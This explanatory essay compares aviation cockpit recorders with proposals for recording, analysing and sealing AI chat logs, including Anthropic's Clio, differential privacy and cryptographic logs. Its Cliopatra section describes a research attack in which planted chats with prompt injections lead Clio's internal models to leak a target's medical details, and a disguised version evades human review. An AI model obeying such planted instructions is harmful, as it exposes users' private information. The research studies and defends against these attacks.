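On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed the plane, and all 177 people on board survived. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) gives 5:12 p.m. as the time the cabin lost pressure. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of audio, so someone had to stop it by about 7:12 p.m. to save the recording of the blowout.

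The airline's manual required the crew to pull the breaker, but they did not. By the time maintenance staff reached the aircraft, the recorder had erased all its audio from the flight. "There was nothing on the cockpit voice recorder," the NTSB's chair said, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2024).

While the pilots were wearing oxygen masks, the captain and a flight attendant repeatedly failed to reach each other over the intercom. Without the lost recording, the NTSB could not determine whether anything besides the noise caused the failures, so it did not know whether to recommend changes to equipment, procedures or training.

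Investigators still found that the panel blew out because workers at Boeing's factory had opened it and closed it again without reinstalling four bolts. Boeing's rules required a record of the removal, but nobody had made one, and none of the workers said they knew who had opened the panel. A cockpit recorder could not have supplied that information. In an AI investigation, the equivalent would be a complete chat log with no record of a change to the memory software.

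The aircraft also had a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and speed. Such a recorder must hold at least 25 hours of data, and this one held about 68, including the accident. The flight data, which are less private than the cockpit conversation, were thus kept much longer. An AI company could likewise keep its records of memory changes much longer than users' conversations.

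### The dispute over 25 hours

The NTSB had asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, after a near-disaster in San Francisco. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft. By the time the airline understood how serious this was, the recorder had recorded over the approach, so investigators could not hear what the pilots had said.

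In its report on flight 1282, the NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that suffered because a recorder had overwritten its data. Ten concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. These are the near misses investigators most want to understand before one becomes a collision, but the aircraft may keep flying afterward, and its recorder may then overwrite the data.

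At the FAA's figure of 75 investigations a year, 22 losses would be about 4% of the cases in that period, though this estimate is rough because the two agencies may count different things. To prevent those losses, each recorder has to hold 12.5 times as much conversation. Even a 25-hour recorder might not have prevented them all, since the NTSB does not know how long every recorder kept running.

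The FAA proposed the longer period in December 2023, a month before the Alaska accident. Of the 114 comments it received, 37 raised privacy concerns. Pilots and their unions feared leaks, discipline and prosecution. Some warned that crews would speak less freely, which is dangerous because pilots catch each other's mistakes by talking. Others objected that a 25-hour recording would include earlier flights unrelated to the accident.

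The objection about earlier flights is strong. A two-hour recording covers most or all of a short flight, while a 25-hour recording can include the previous day's work. An investigator may need the earlier audio to assess fatigue, but an employer could also search it for complaints about management.

The FAA replied that it is not allowed to use recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, and that nobody had reported it misusing one. It also said it has no authority over what airlines do with the recordings they hold. That reply is weak, because several of the pilots' fears were about employers and foreign prosecutors.

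*Public Law 118–63* (U.S. Congress, 2024) had already dealt with part of the problem, and it also bars airlines from using recordings to discipline crew members. The Air Line Pilots Association says it lobbied for recorder protections in the bill (ALPA, 2024). The law gives the FAA until May 2027 to issue a further rule against unauthorised disclosure and deliberate erasure. But it expressly allows federal agencies to use recordings in criminal investigations, so pilots still have reason to worry about prosecution.

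The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, an August 2026 notice, sets out the current deadlines, which apply only to aircraft that must carry a voice recorder.

| Aircraft | When 25 hours becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| New airliners | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other large new aircraft with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
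| Smaller new aircraft outside airline service | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |

The United States was late to require 25-hour cockpit voice recorders. ICAO adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016 for large commercial aircraft built from 2021, and Europe has a similar rule. Cost does not explain the delay for new aircraft, since the FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one.

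Stopping the recorder promptly can also preserve a recording. Two hours would have been enough on flight 1282 if someone had pulled the breaker, and the NTSB thinks the airline's new procedures, which also make ground staff responsible, would probably have worked. In 2002 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require crews to stop the recorder after a serious event, but the FAA only advised airlines to do so. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency issued a safety alert on preserving recordings. The longer loop is still needed when nobody yet knows that anything serious has happened, as in San Francisco, because nobody then has a reason to stop the recorder.

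### Flight recorders for robots and AI

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017. It would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant data about its internal state, so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. With two colleagues, they published a draft open standard for social robots in 2022. In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament similarly called for advanced robots to record every transaction and the logic behind their decisions.

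The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has also recommended audit trails modelled on flight recorders, and in 2017 he called for a National Algorithms Safety Board. Such a board matters as much as the recorder, because without outside review a company could keep an excellent log that nobody else reads.

The most relevant criticism comes from a wider debate about transparency. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that looking inside a system does not necessarily let people understand or control it, because its behaviour also depends on the people and institutions around it. They added that transparency can threaten privacy and discourage honest conversation. Although they were not writing about flight recorders, Boeing's missing paperwork supports their first point and the pilots' comments echo the second.

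A recorder can also be far more intrusive in a home than in a cockpit, since a care robot's sensors may include a camera in a bedroom. Recording every transaction, as the European Parliament wanted, copies aviation's black box without the overwriting that makes it tolerable.

### What an AI company could copy

A chat company could keep full logs in a short loop and freeze one user's recent history when something goes wrong. The trigger could be a complaint from the user, a call from a doctor, or an automatic check that finds two conflicting doses. Software can freeze the log instantly, so saving the evidence need not depend on a busy person remembering to pull a circuit breaker.

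Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and keeps each for 30 days. Ten users a day trigger a freeze, and each freeze keeps 20 conversations for a year. The service would then hold about 73,000 frozen conversations on top of the 30 million in the loop, compared with 365 million if it kept every conversation for a year. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much a good trigger can protect privacy by reducing the number of conversations kept.

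A cockpit recorder overwrites what is normally the only recording, but a chat may also be stored in backups, analytics systems and training data. The company would have to delete every copy on the same schedule, and it could not use frozen logs for training or advertising. An independent investigator would decide which passages to publish.

The NTSB can withhold the recording of the pilots' voices and still publish the words that explain the accident. This compromise is hard to apply to text chats, where the private information is in the words themselves. An investigator could instead publish a short account of the error and show the original passage only to people who need to check the account.

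### Where the comparison breaks down

Pilots are paid employees on duty who know about the recorder, and their unions can bargain over its use. A chatbot user, by contrast, may be at home asking about a lump or a failing marriage. Users have no comparable union, so a legislature would have to write their protections.

Pilots and chatbot users also need protection from different things. A pilot may have caused the accident and fears punishment, while a chatbot user is often the person harmed. Rules that keep recordings out of lawsuits make sense for pilots but could prevent users from proving a claim. Rules for AI logs should therefore give users access to their own logs and restrict access for everyone else.

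A crash is also obvious, while many AI harms, like the bromide poisoning, build up unnoticed. In the dosage example, a two-hour loop would have erased the day 9 session 25 days before the injury. A 30-day loop would have kept the session only if the injury itself had triggered the freeze. Aviation has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the NTSB marks notification as delayed in three of its 22 cases.

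Most countries have no AI investigator with the NTSB's powers and independence. The NTSB can take custody of a recorder and criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. Its report on flight 1282 named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause. The EU's AI regulators can demand logs, but their job is to enforce the law, so companies have more reason to be defensive with them.

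There are partial exceptions. The NTSB has investigated crashes of partly automated cars. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body examines failures in health care without assigning blame, and the law restricts disclosure of the evidence it gathers. It could investigate a hospital's AI assistant that gave a patient the wrong dose, but probably not a consumer app that gave the same dose to someone at home.

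## Anthropic's aggregate analysis of chats and the attack on it

Anthropic has a tool meant to let its staff study millions of Claude chats without reading any of them. A language model reads the chats, and people see only descriptions of large groups of them. Anthropic introduced the tool as Clio and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

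Such a tool could show that a fault was affecting many users without identifying them. In 2026, researchers extracted private details from a copy of the tool.

### How Clio groups chats

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process, which has five main steps:

1. A model reads each chat and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. It has instructions to leave out names and other private details.
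2. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Clio drops every cluster that contains too few chats or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again leaving out private details.
5. Another model rates the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that fail.

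A rating of 1 means the text could identify one person or a small group. The lowest acceptable rating, 3, means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with academic research and work down to cancer immunology.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 chats. About 10% of the raw chats contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the answers from step 1. None of the final summaries scored 3 or below. They also tested the rating model on 1,237 texts, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly. These tests measured accidental leaks and did not include deliberate attempts to extract information.

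When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, it put 94% in the right broad category. A run on 100,000 chats cost about $49, so a company could afford to repeat it often.

### A pilot with outside researchers

In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot with three outside groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May. METR's conversations came from the programming tool Claude Code, and the other groups' came from the Claude app. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and totals, whereas the newspapers suing OpenAI received de-identified chats.

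In August, Anthropic announced early results from the pilot, including Stanford's finding that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Conversations were most likely to involve such tasks when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. The researchers learned this without seeing any chats, and it suggests where to look for incidents.

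A badly worded question can sort chats into misleading categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that these errors are hard to catch because the privacy protection stops anyone from reading the chats. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's chats.

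Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several weaknesses that would matter in a search for incidents. If Claude is asked to name a problem in each chat, it will name one every time, however minor. Cluster descriptions tend to emphasise the worst chats in the cluster. Each chat goes into only one cluster, but roughly 10% of chats in the Claude app cover several topics. A question about a dose in a long chat about travel could therefore be hidden in the travel cluster. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster can appear to grow by chance.

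Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster description before releasing it. In each study they edited or withheld less than 5% of the descriptions, and they told the researchers why. Among descriptions of misuse, they removed only those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The researchers could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. But Anthropic decided what data the researchers received, which would be a more serious problem if they were investigating Anthropic's own mistakes.

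Anthropic also gave the clusters to privacy testers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not consider this a breach, since the link revealed nothing about any particular person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

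### How planted chats can expose a real one

The Imperial testers worked from finished clusters, so they could not test what happens when an attacker adds chats before the analysis. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on a copy of Clio they built from its published description. They did not attack Anthropic's system or any real user.

The researchers used a language model to write 100 medical chats, each of which mentioned a person's age, sex, symptoms and medical history. They ran the copy 100 times, each time on one of these target chats mixed with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the person's age, sex and one symptom, as well as the list of possible diseases, and wanted to learn which disease was in the person's history.

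The attack exploits Clio's minimum cluster size. If Clio drops clusters of fewer than 50 chats, the attacker plants 49 that resemble what the target probably wrote. Clio then publishes a summary of the cluster only if the target's chat joins it and brings the total to 50.

The planted chats also contain prompt injections, which instruct the models inside Clio to keep the medical history in the summary. Because the planted chats name no disease, any disease in the summary almost certainly comes from the target. In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted, calls this a clever version of an old attack. Researchers have known for decades that hiding someone in a group fails if an attacker can fill the rest of the group.

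Annamalai and colleagues tried the attack on copies of Clio running on four model families. The table shows the results for 100 targets when the attacker knew one symptom.

| Models running Clio | Diseases found by the full attack | Answers from a cautious attacker | Correct cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama | 42 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma | 44 | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen | 81 | 65 | 64 |

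In the full attack, the attacker guesses whenever Clio's summaries reveal nothing, so some of the 39 diseases found with Claude are lucky guesses. A language model that saw only the age, sex and symptom named 22 of the 100 diseases correctly, and 36 when given a few worked examples. With these better guesses, a simpler version of the attack on Claude found 44 diseases instead of 34, but its lead over guessing alone shrank from 12 to 8.

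The cautious attacker provides better evidence of a leak. It answers only after finding a summary that matches the target and names a disease. With Claude, it answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right about all of them, while guessing would have been right about only four. A victim is worse off when the attacker knows the answer is correct, because a blackmailer or an employer can act on it with confidence.

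The paper's headline figures come from different settings and are easy to misread:

- 39% is the full attack on Claude.
- 65% with nearly 100% precision is the cautious attack on Qwen, a family of models for which nobody had adjusted Clio's instructions.
- "Close to 100%" also refers to Qwen, but with an attacker who knows five symptoms. Guessing alone then finds about half of the diseases.

The attack becomes much weaker as Clio analyses more chats, because the target's chat is less likely to be clustered with the planted ones. With Claude and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker extracted 26% of the diseases from runs of 1,000 chats, 8% from runs of 10,000 and 2% from runs of 100,000, without a wrong answer. The 2% figure represents two targets out of 100, so the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%.

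Annamalai and colleagues gave the model that performs Clio's privacy check 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and it flagged none. More than half received the top score of 5. The model's explanations cited the absence of names and described age and sex as common facts. Its 98% score in the earlier test is therefore weak evidence that it can detect leaks in which ordinary facts together identify someone.

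The attack also works on other secrets. Annamalai and colleagues wrote 100 programming chats that each contained an unguessable, random 24-character access key, and the attacker recovered 56 of the keys. But each chat told the assistant to reproduce its key exactly, which may have made the key more likely to remain after the first step.

### Would it work on the real system?

Anthropic's appendix includes a threat model, which lists the attacks and harms the company tries to guard against. In it, Anthropic calls planting chats possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic discloses the period a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant the chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be selected by random sampling, form a large enough cluster and pass both automated and human review.

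Sampling is the strongest of these defences. If Claude's users have 100 million chats during the study period and Anthropic samples 250,000 of them, each chat has a 1 in 400 chance of being included. An attacker would have to plant about 20,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat would still probably be left out. Even if the attack then succeeded 2% of the time when the target's chat was included, the chance of exposing a chosen chat would be 1 in 20,000. The real system also requires a minimum number of accounts per cluster, so the attacker would need many fake accounts.

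Annamalai and colleagues reply that an attacker can plant extra chats to compensate for sampling. Most attempts would fail, but the attacker would know which had succeeded. The researchers also built a disguised version of the attack, whose summaries look harmless to a human reviewer. With Claude and five known symptoms, the disguised attack extracted 25% of the diseases, compared with 26% for the undisguised one. Their response weakens the argument from human review more than the argument from sampling.

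A narrower study would be easier to attack. Clio can analyse a filtered set of chats, such as those about elections. If a million of the 100 million chats were about medication and Anthropic sampled 250,000 of those, the target's chat would have a one in four chance of being included.

The two sides could also disagree about whether the attack reveals private information at all, since the summaries contain no names. Clio's instructions mention names, places and contact details, but not diseases. Annamalai and colleagues answer that Anthropic's privacy promise was much broader. Anthropic's own threat model supports them, because under it, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person is a harm even if the data never states that fact directly.

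Desfontaines suggested in March that Clio might not need stronger protection in practice, partly because Anthropic probably did not share the data publicly. Anthropic has since published the clusters from the pilot, so an outside attacker can now read them without an employee's help.

The experiments show that Clio's design does not guarantee privacy, especially in small runs, but they are not evidence that anyone has extracted a real user's secrets. The copy that used Claude ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be better at ignoring planted instructions.

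### A count with noise added

Even without planted chats, exact totals can reveal something about one person. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of a cluster of 100 chats in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% showed medium frustration. If high is the only other category, a reader can work out that exactly one user was highly frustrated, even if Anthropic withholds that figure.

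Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. It works by adding random noise. Let M be a randomised analysis, and let D and D′ be two collections of chats that are identical except that one of them contains an extra chat. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta), which is often zero, allows for a very small chance that the limit set by ε fails. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, adding one chat can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. The limit is 2.7 times for ε = 1 and 148 times for ε = 5.

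This limit holds regardless of what the attacker already knows or which other chats the attacker has planted. In the *Cliopatra* attack, Clio publishes a summary only if the target's chat joins the 49 planted ones. Differential privacy with a small budget prevents one chat from having such a large effect on what Clio publishes.

Suppose a provider wants to publish the number of chats last week that led its assistant to save a dose ten times too high. The true count is 12 with one particular user's chat and 11 without it. The provider adds a random integer x to the count, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). With ε = 1, the chances are as follows.

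| Published count | Chance if the true count is 12 | Chance if it is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 17% |
| 11 | 17% | 46% |
| 12 | 46% | 17% |
| 13 | 17% | 6% |
| 14 | 6% | 2% |

In every row, one chance is 2.7 times the other, apart from rounding. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the user's chat was included should, after seeing the number 12, be 73% sure that it was. With ε = 0.1, they would be only 52% sure.

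With ε = 1, the published count is within two of the truth 93% of the time, which is close enough to show that the fault is real. With ε = 0.1, the count is typically wrong by about ten. An error of that size hardly matters when the true count is 12,000, but it makes a count of 12 useless. Differential privacy therefore reduces relative accuracy most for rare problems.

### Google's version and what it costs

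In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) designed a system at Google that applies differential privacy to the same task. Peter Kairouz worked on both *Urania* and *Cliopatra*. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five differentially private methods, describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio.

Urania adds noise at three points. It first finds the cluster centres with a noisy method, so that no single chat can move a centre much. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. Finally, a model picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to each keyword's count.

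The model that writes the summaries receives only the most common keywords, not the chats or descriptions of them. A planted chat can therefore add a few votes for words on the list, but it cannot pass an instruction to the summarising model. The budgets for the separate steps add up to the total budget.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chats. They measured how many of the topics the copy found also appeared in Urania's summaries.

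| Total privacy budget ε | Topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters also fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared, which is a problem for anyone looking for an unfamiliar kind of harm. A language model preferred Urania's summaries to those from the copy of Clio 62% to 70% of the time, but both systems scored below 1.4 out of 5 for how well their summaries described the original chats.

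Even the strongest setting in this test has a weak formal guarantee, since ε = 5 allows a 148-fold difference. In practice, noise can protect people better than the formal guarantee does. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with ε = 25, where the formal limit is a factor of about 72 billion. With Claude models, the cautious attacker's answers were right only 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio, because the noise put unrelated diseases into the summaries. With ε = 50, the answers were right 65% of the time.

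Google has since used Urania with a far smaller privacy budget. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. Their total privacy budget was at most 0.04, so including one conversation could make any published result at most 1.04 times as likely. They still obtained about 830 clusters, with titles such as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing".

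Random sampling helps keep the budget that low, because any given conversation is probably not in the sample. If a company gives each conversation a 1% chance of being sampled, for instance, an analysis with a budget of 1.6 on the sample has a budget of 0.04 for the whole collection. The researchers also wanted broad patterns and excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. They acknowledge that the noise prevented precise comparisons of some features, such as how complex the language was in different kinds of request.

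The guarantee in both Google papers covers one conversation, but a person may have hundreds. For someone with five relevant chats, like the user in the dosage example, the effective budget is five times as large. An ε of 0.04 per chat becomes 0.2, which is still strong protection, but an ε of 5 becomes 25, which guarantees almost nothing.

### What investigators can learn from aggregates

Aggregates are most useful for detecting a fault that affects many people. As in the example of the EU's health data system, a jump in wrongly saved doses after an update would strongly suggest that the update was the cause. The provider could then preserve the logs before they were deleted. If it had counted the wrong doses before deleting the chats, it could also keep the weekly totals and use them later to work out when the fault began.

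Very small shares are hard to measure when nobody checks the individual chats. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% of American conversations on Claude broke its election rules. That would be about five conversations in a sample of 250,000. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100,000, two or three of those five would be false alarms.

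Aggregates are almost useless for investigating a single injury. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not suited to finding rare but serious cases, such as a single example of extreme misuse. In the dosage example, the day 9 session would probably not be in the sample. If it were, Clio would either drop it because its cluster was too small or describe it as one of thousands of questions about medication. Clio also analyses each conversation separately, so it would not connect the wrong dose on day 9 with the right one on day 1.

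Differential privacy makes this limit explicit. It requires the published result to be almost equally likely whether or not the injured user's chat is in the data, so the result cannot be good evidence of what happened in that chat, even with better models or larger samples.

Anthropic therefore runs a separate version of Clio for safety work. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, its results can be linked to individual accounts, and only a few authorised staff can see them. Tamkin and colleagues explain that this version omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, which would otherwise hide a single offender.

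The safety version has helped to catch groups of accounts whose chats looked harmless individually. In one case, Clio found many accounts being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. Authorised staff needed access to the accounts to confirm this lead. They concluded that the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and banned them.

An investigator looking into an injury would also need the version of the analysis that can be traced to accounts. Anthropic controls that version, and outside researchers have so far received only the aggregate one. Researchers who noticed a cluster of suspicious medical advice would have to ask Anthropic to examine the chats behind it.

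## Encrypted logs that several parties must open together

Anthropic's account-linked version of Clio can help with individual cases, but Anthropic alone decides who may use it. A sealed log would divide control over access among several independent parties. The provider would store every conversation in encrypted form, and each party would hold part of the key, so nobody could read a record alone. Most components of this design are decades old.

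### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns any file into a short number called its hash. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes how a service can use hashes to certify a document's date without seeing the document. The client sends only the hash, and each certificate includes information from the previous one, which links them into a chain.

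In a log, the hash of record number i is

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

where H is the hash function, r_i is the record, h_(i−1) is the previous record's hash, and ‖ means joining the two. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.

Suppose a log has three records, each containing only the dose in the assistant's memory. Starting from a hash of 1, a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the dose, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Someone at the provider then changes the day 9 dose from 50 to 5 to hide the error.

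| Record | Original dose | Original hash | Altered dose | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Day 9 | 50 | 37 | 5 | 89 |
| Day 17 | 50 | 18 | 50 | 91 |

If the forger changes only the dose, it no longer matches the stored hash of 37. If the forger also replaces 37 with 89, the day 17 hash is wrong. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute that hash too, and the forged log will look consistent. Haber and Stornetta recognised that such a fake chain was the remaining way to cheat.

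The forgery fails if an outsider has a copy of the last genuine hash, 18. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has run such a chain since 1995, and its current hash has appeared in the New York Times. To change an old record without detection, a forger would have to change every copy of the newspaper.

### Deleting a record by destroying its key

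A company that deletes a conversation may still have copies in its backups. Boneh and Lipton (1996) solved this problem for backup tapes in *A Revocable Backup System*. Their system encrypts each file with its own random key before copying it to tape. To delete the file, the system erases the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once, even to the file's owner.

The system must also back up the keys, or a disk failure would delete everything. It encrypts the file of keys with a master key that changes at every backup, and keeps only the newest master key. A deletion therefore becomes final at the next backup, within a day if backups are daily. Perlman (2007), in *File System Design with Assured Delete*, warns that keys meant for destruction are much harder to manage than permanent ones, because the company needs copies in many places to avoid losing a key too early but must later destroy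 all of them.

Removing a record from a hash chain normally breaks the chain. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, compute the chain from the encrypted text, so anyone can check it without reading the records, even after the company destroys a key. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, uses a similar method for AI agents, in which the system clears a record's encrypted content but leaves its row in the log. An investigator could then see that a day 9 record had existed, but not what the user wrote.

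*Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, stores hashes in place of sensitive values so that a company can later prove what a value was. But if the value is short, such as a drug dose, anyone with the hash could hash every plausible dose and look for a match. The company should therefore add a long random number to the dose before hashing it. If the company later destroyed both the number and the original dose, nobody could use the hash to guess the dose.

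### Splitting the key among three holders

A single keyholder could read every record, and could lose the key. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to divide a key into n shares so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

When any two of three holders can recover the key, the method uses a straight line. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two holders can work out the line from their points, but one holder can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. The calculations keep only remainders after division by a prime number, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

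Suppose the key is 7 and the prime is 11. The program that splits the key picks a random slope, here 3, and computes q(x) = 7 + 3x:

- The provider gets q(1) = 10.
- The regulator gets q(2) = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- The user's representative gets q(3) = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

The provider and the regulator can recover the key by computing 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The regulator and the representective compute 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The provider alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. For each of the 11 possible keys, exactly one slope fits that point, so all 11 remain equally likely however much computing power the provider has.

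Real keys are much longer, often 256 bits, but a share is no larger than the key. If a service created one key for each of a million conversations a day, each holder would receive about 32 megabytes of shares daily.

The holders can also replace their shares without changing the key, by using a new line that crosses the axis at the same height. If they did this between March and June, a thief could not combine the provider's share stolen in March with a regulator's share stolen in June.

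### Counting the openings in public

Two holders could still open records far too often, but a public register would let outsiders see how often they do. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes such a register for American surveillance orders, which courts often seal and then forget to unseal.

When a judge issues an order, the judge posts a commitment to it on a ledger that nobody can edit. The commitment fixes the order's contents without revealing them. The entry also gives the date the secrecy ends, so the public can ask for the order then. The police post a commitment to their request for data, with a mathematical proof that it matches an order, and the technology company does the same for its response. The proofs reveal neither the target nor the data.

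The courts can also publish totals without pooling their files. Each judge splits a count, such as the number of orders against Google, into twelve shares, one for each regional appeals court. The appeals courts' servers then compute the total without learning any judge's count.

Each time the keyholders open a sealed chat log, they could publish the date, a general reason, and a cryptographic commitment to the record's number and the requester's name. If openings rose from 20 a day to 2,000, journalists could ask why. Once secrecy was no longer necessary, the keyholders could open the commitment to let the user see who had read the conversation.

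The ledger contains only what people post. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that if the police and a company both stay silent, technology cannot reveal what they did. The researchers want judges to check the ledger when someone offers the data as evidence. A similar rule for chats would make secretly opened records less useful in court, but no less useful to a blackmailer. In 2018 the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges, according to MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*.

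### Processing requests without keeping them

Splitting the key doesn't stop the provider from copying a conversation before encrypting it. The model needs readable text, so the text has to exist somewhere on the provider's machines.

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator can't read its contents. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use these environments to protect fingerprints and keys. Remote attestation is how the hardware proves which program is running inside. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it, and the user's device compares that hash with a published one. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only the approved program can read it.

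Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a cloud AI service, built in 2024, whose servers delete a user's data after returning the response and have no general-purpose logging. Apple's engineers cannot log in remotely, even during an outage, and only predefined, reviewed measurements can leave a server. Each restart also changes the disk encryption keys, so anything a server wrote to disk by mistake becomes unreadable.

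Apple publishes the hash of each software version in a public log and makes the software available for inspection within 90 days. A user's device will send data only to a server running software listed in that log. Researchers can examine the software for hidden logging, whereas outsiders often cannot check a promise of zero data retention.

*OpenPcc* (2026) objects that Apple both runs the service and makes the chips used to verify it. Its open alternative runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips, so the companies that vouch for the hardware don't run the service. It wipes the prompt and the model's working memory before the response leaves the server. In tests with a small language model, the median delay before the first word rose by 6.73%, and the median loss of speed after that was 3.78%.

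Apple has since begun moving some requests to Google's data centres, where they also run on Intel and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the proof depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak user data. This partly answers the objection for those servers.

If the dosage assistant ran on a system like this, the provider would have no prompt, web page, reasoning text or tool output to give an investigator on day 75, even under a court order. The investigator could still test whether the published software from day 9 dropped decimal points when it wrote memory notes, which could confirm a system factor. But without a copy of those records on the user's own device, nobody could tell whether the user had mistyped the dose or the assistant had read a wrong figure on a web page.

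OpenAI is also studying such designs. In a talk abstract titled *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that attested systems can support strong safety checks without routine human access to chats, and lists incidents, appeals and software updates among the challenges.

A sealed log could use the same hardware with a different program. The program would encrypt the conversation instead of deleting it, split the key, send out the shares and then delete the readable copy. Anyone could check the published program to confirm that it kept nothing else.

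### Proposals for AI agents and their costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) is the closest current proposal. It records each action of an AI agent in eight fields, including the proposed action, any safety check, any human approval, what actually ran and what changed. It encrypts the contents of each event with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can get just those three keys.

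The recorder links the events in a hash chain, groups them in batches of 100 and posts one hash per batch to a public blockchain. The batches are needed because a simple chain does not protect its last record, which no later hash depends on. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted records at ten positions in a test log, the simple chain revealed nine of the ten changes, while the recorder with batches revealed all ten.

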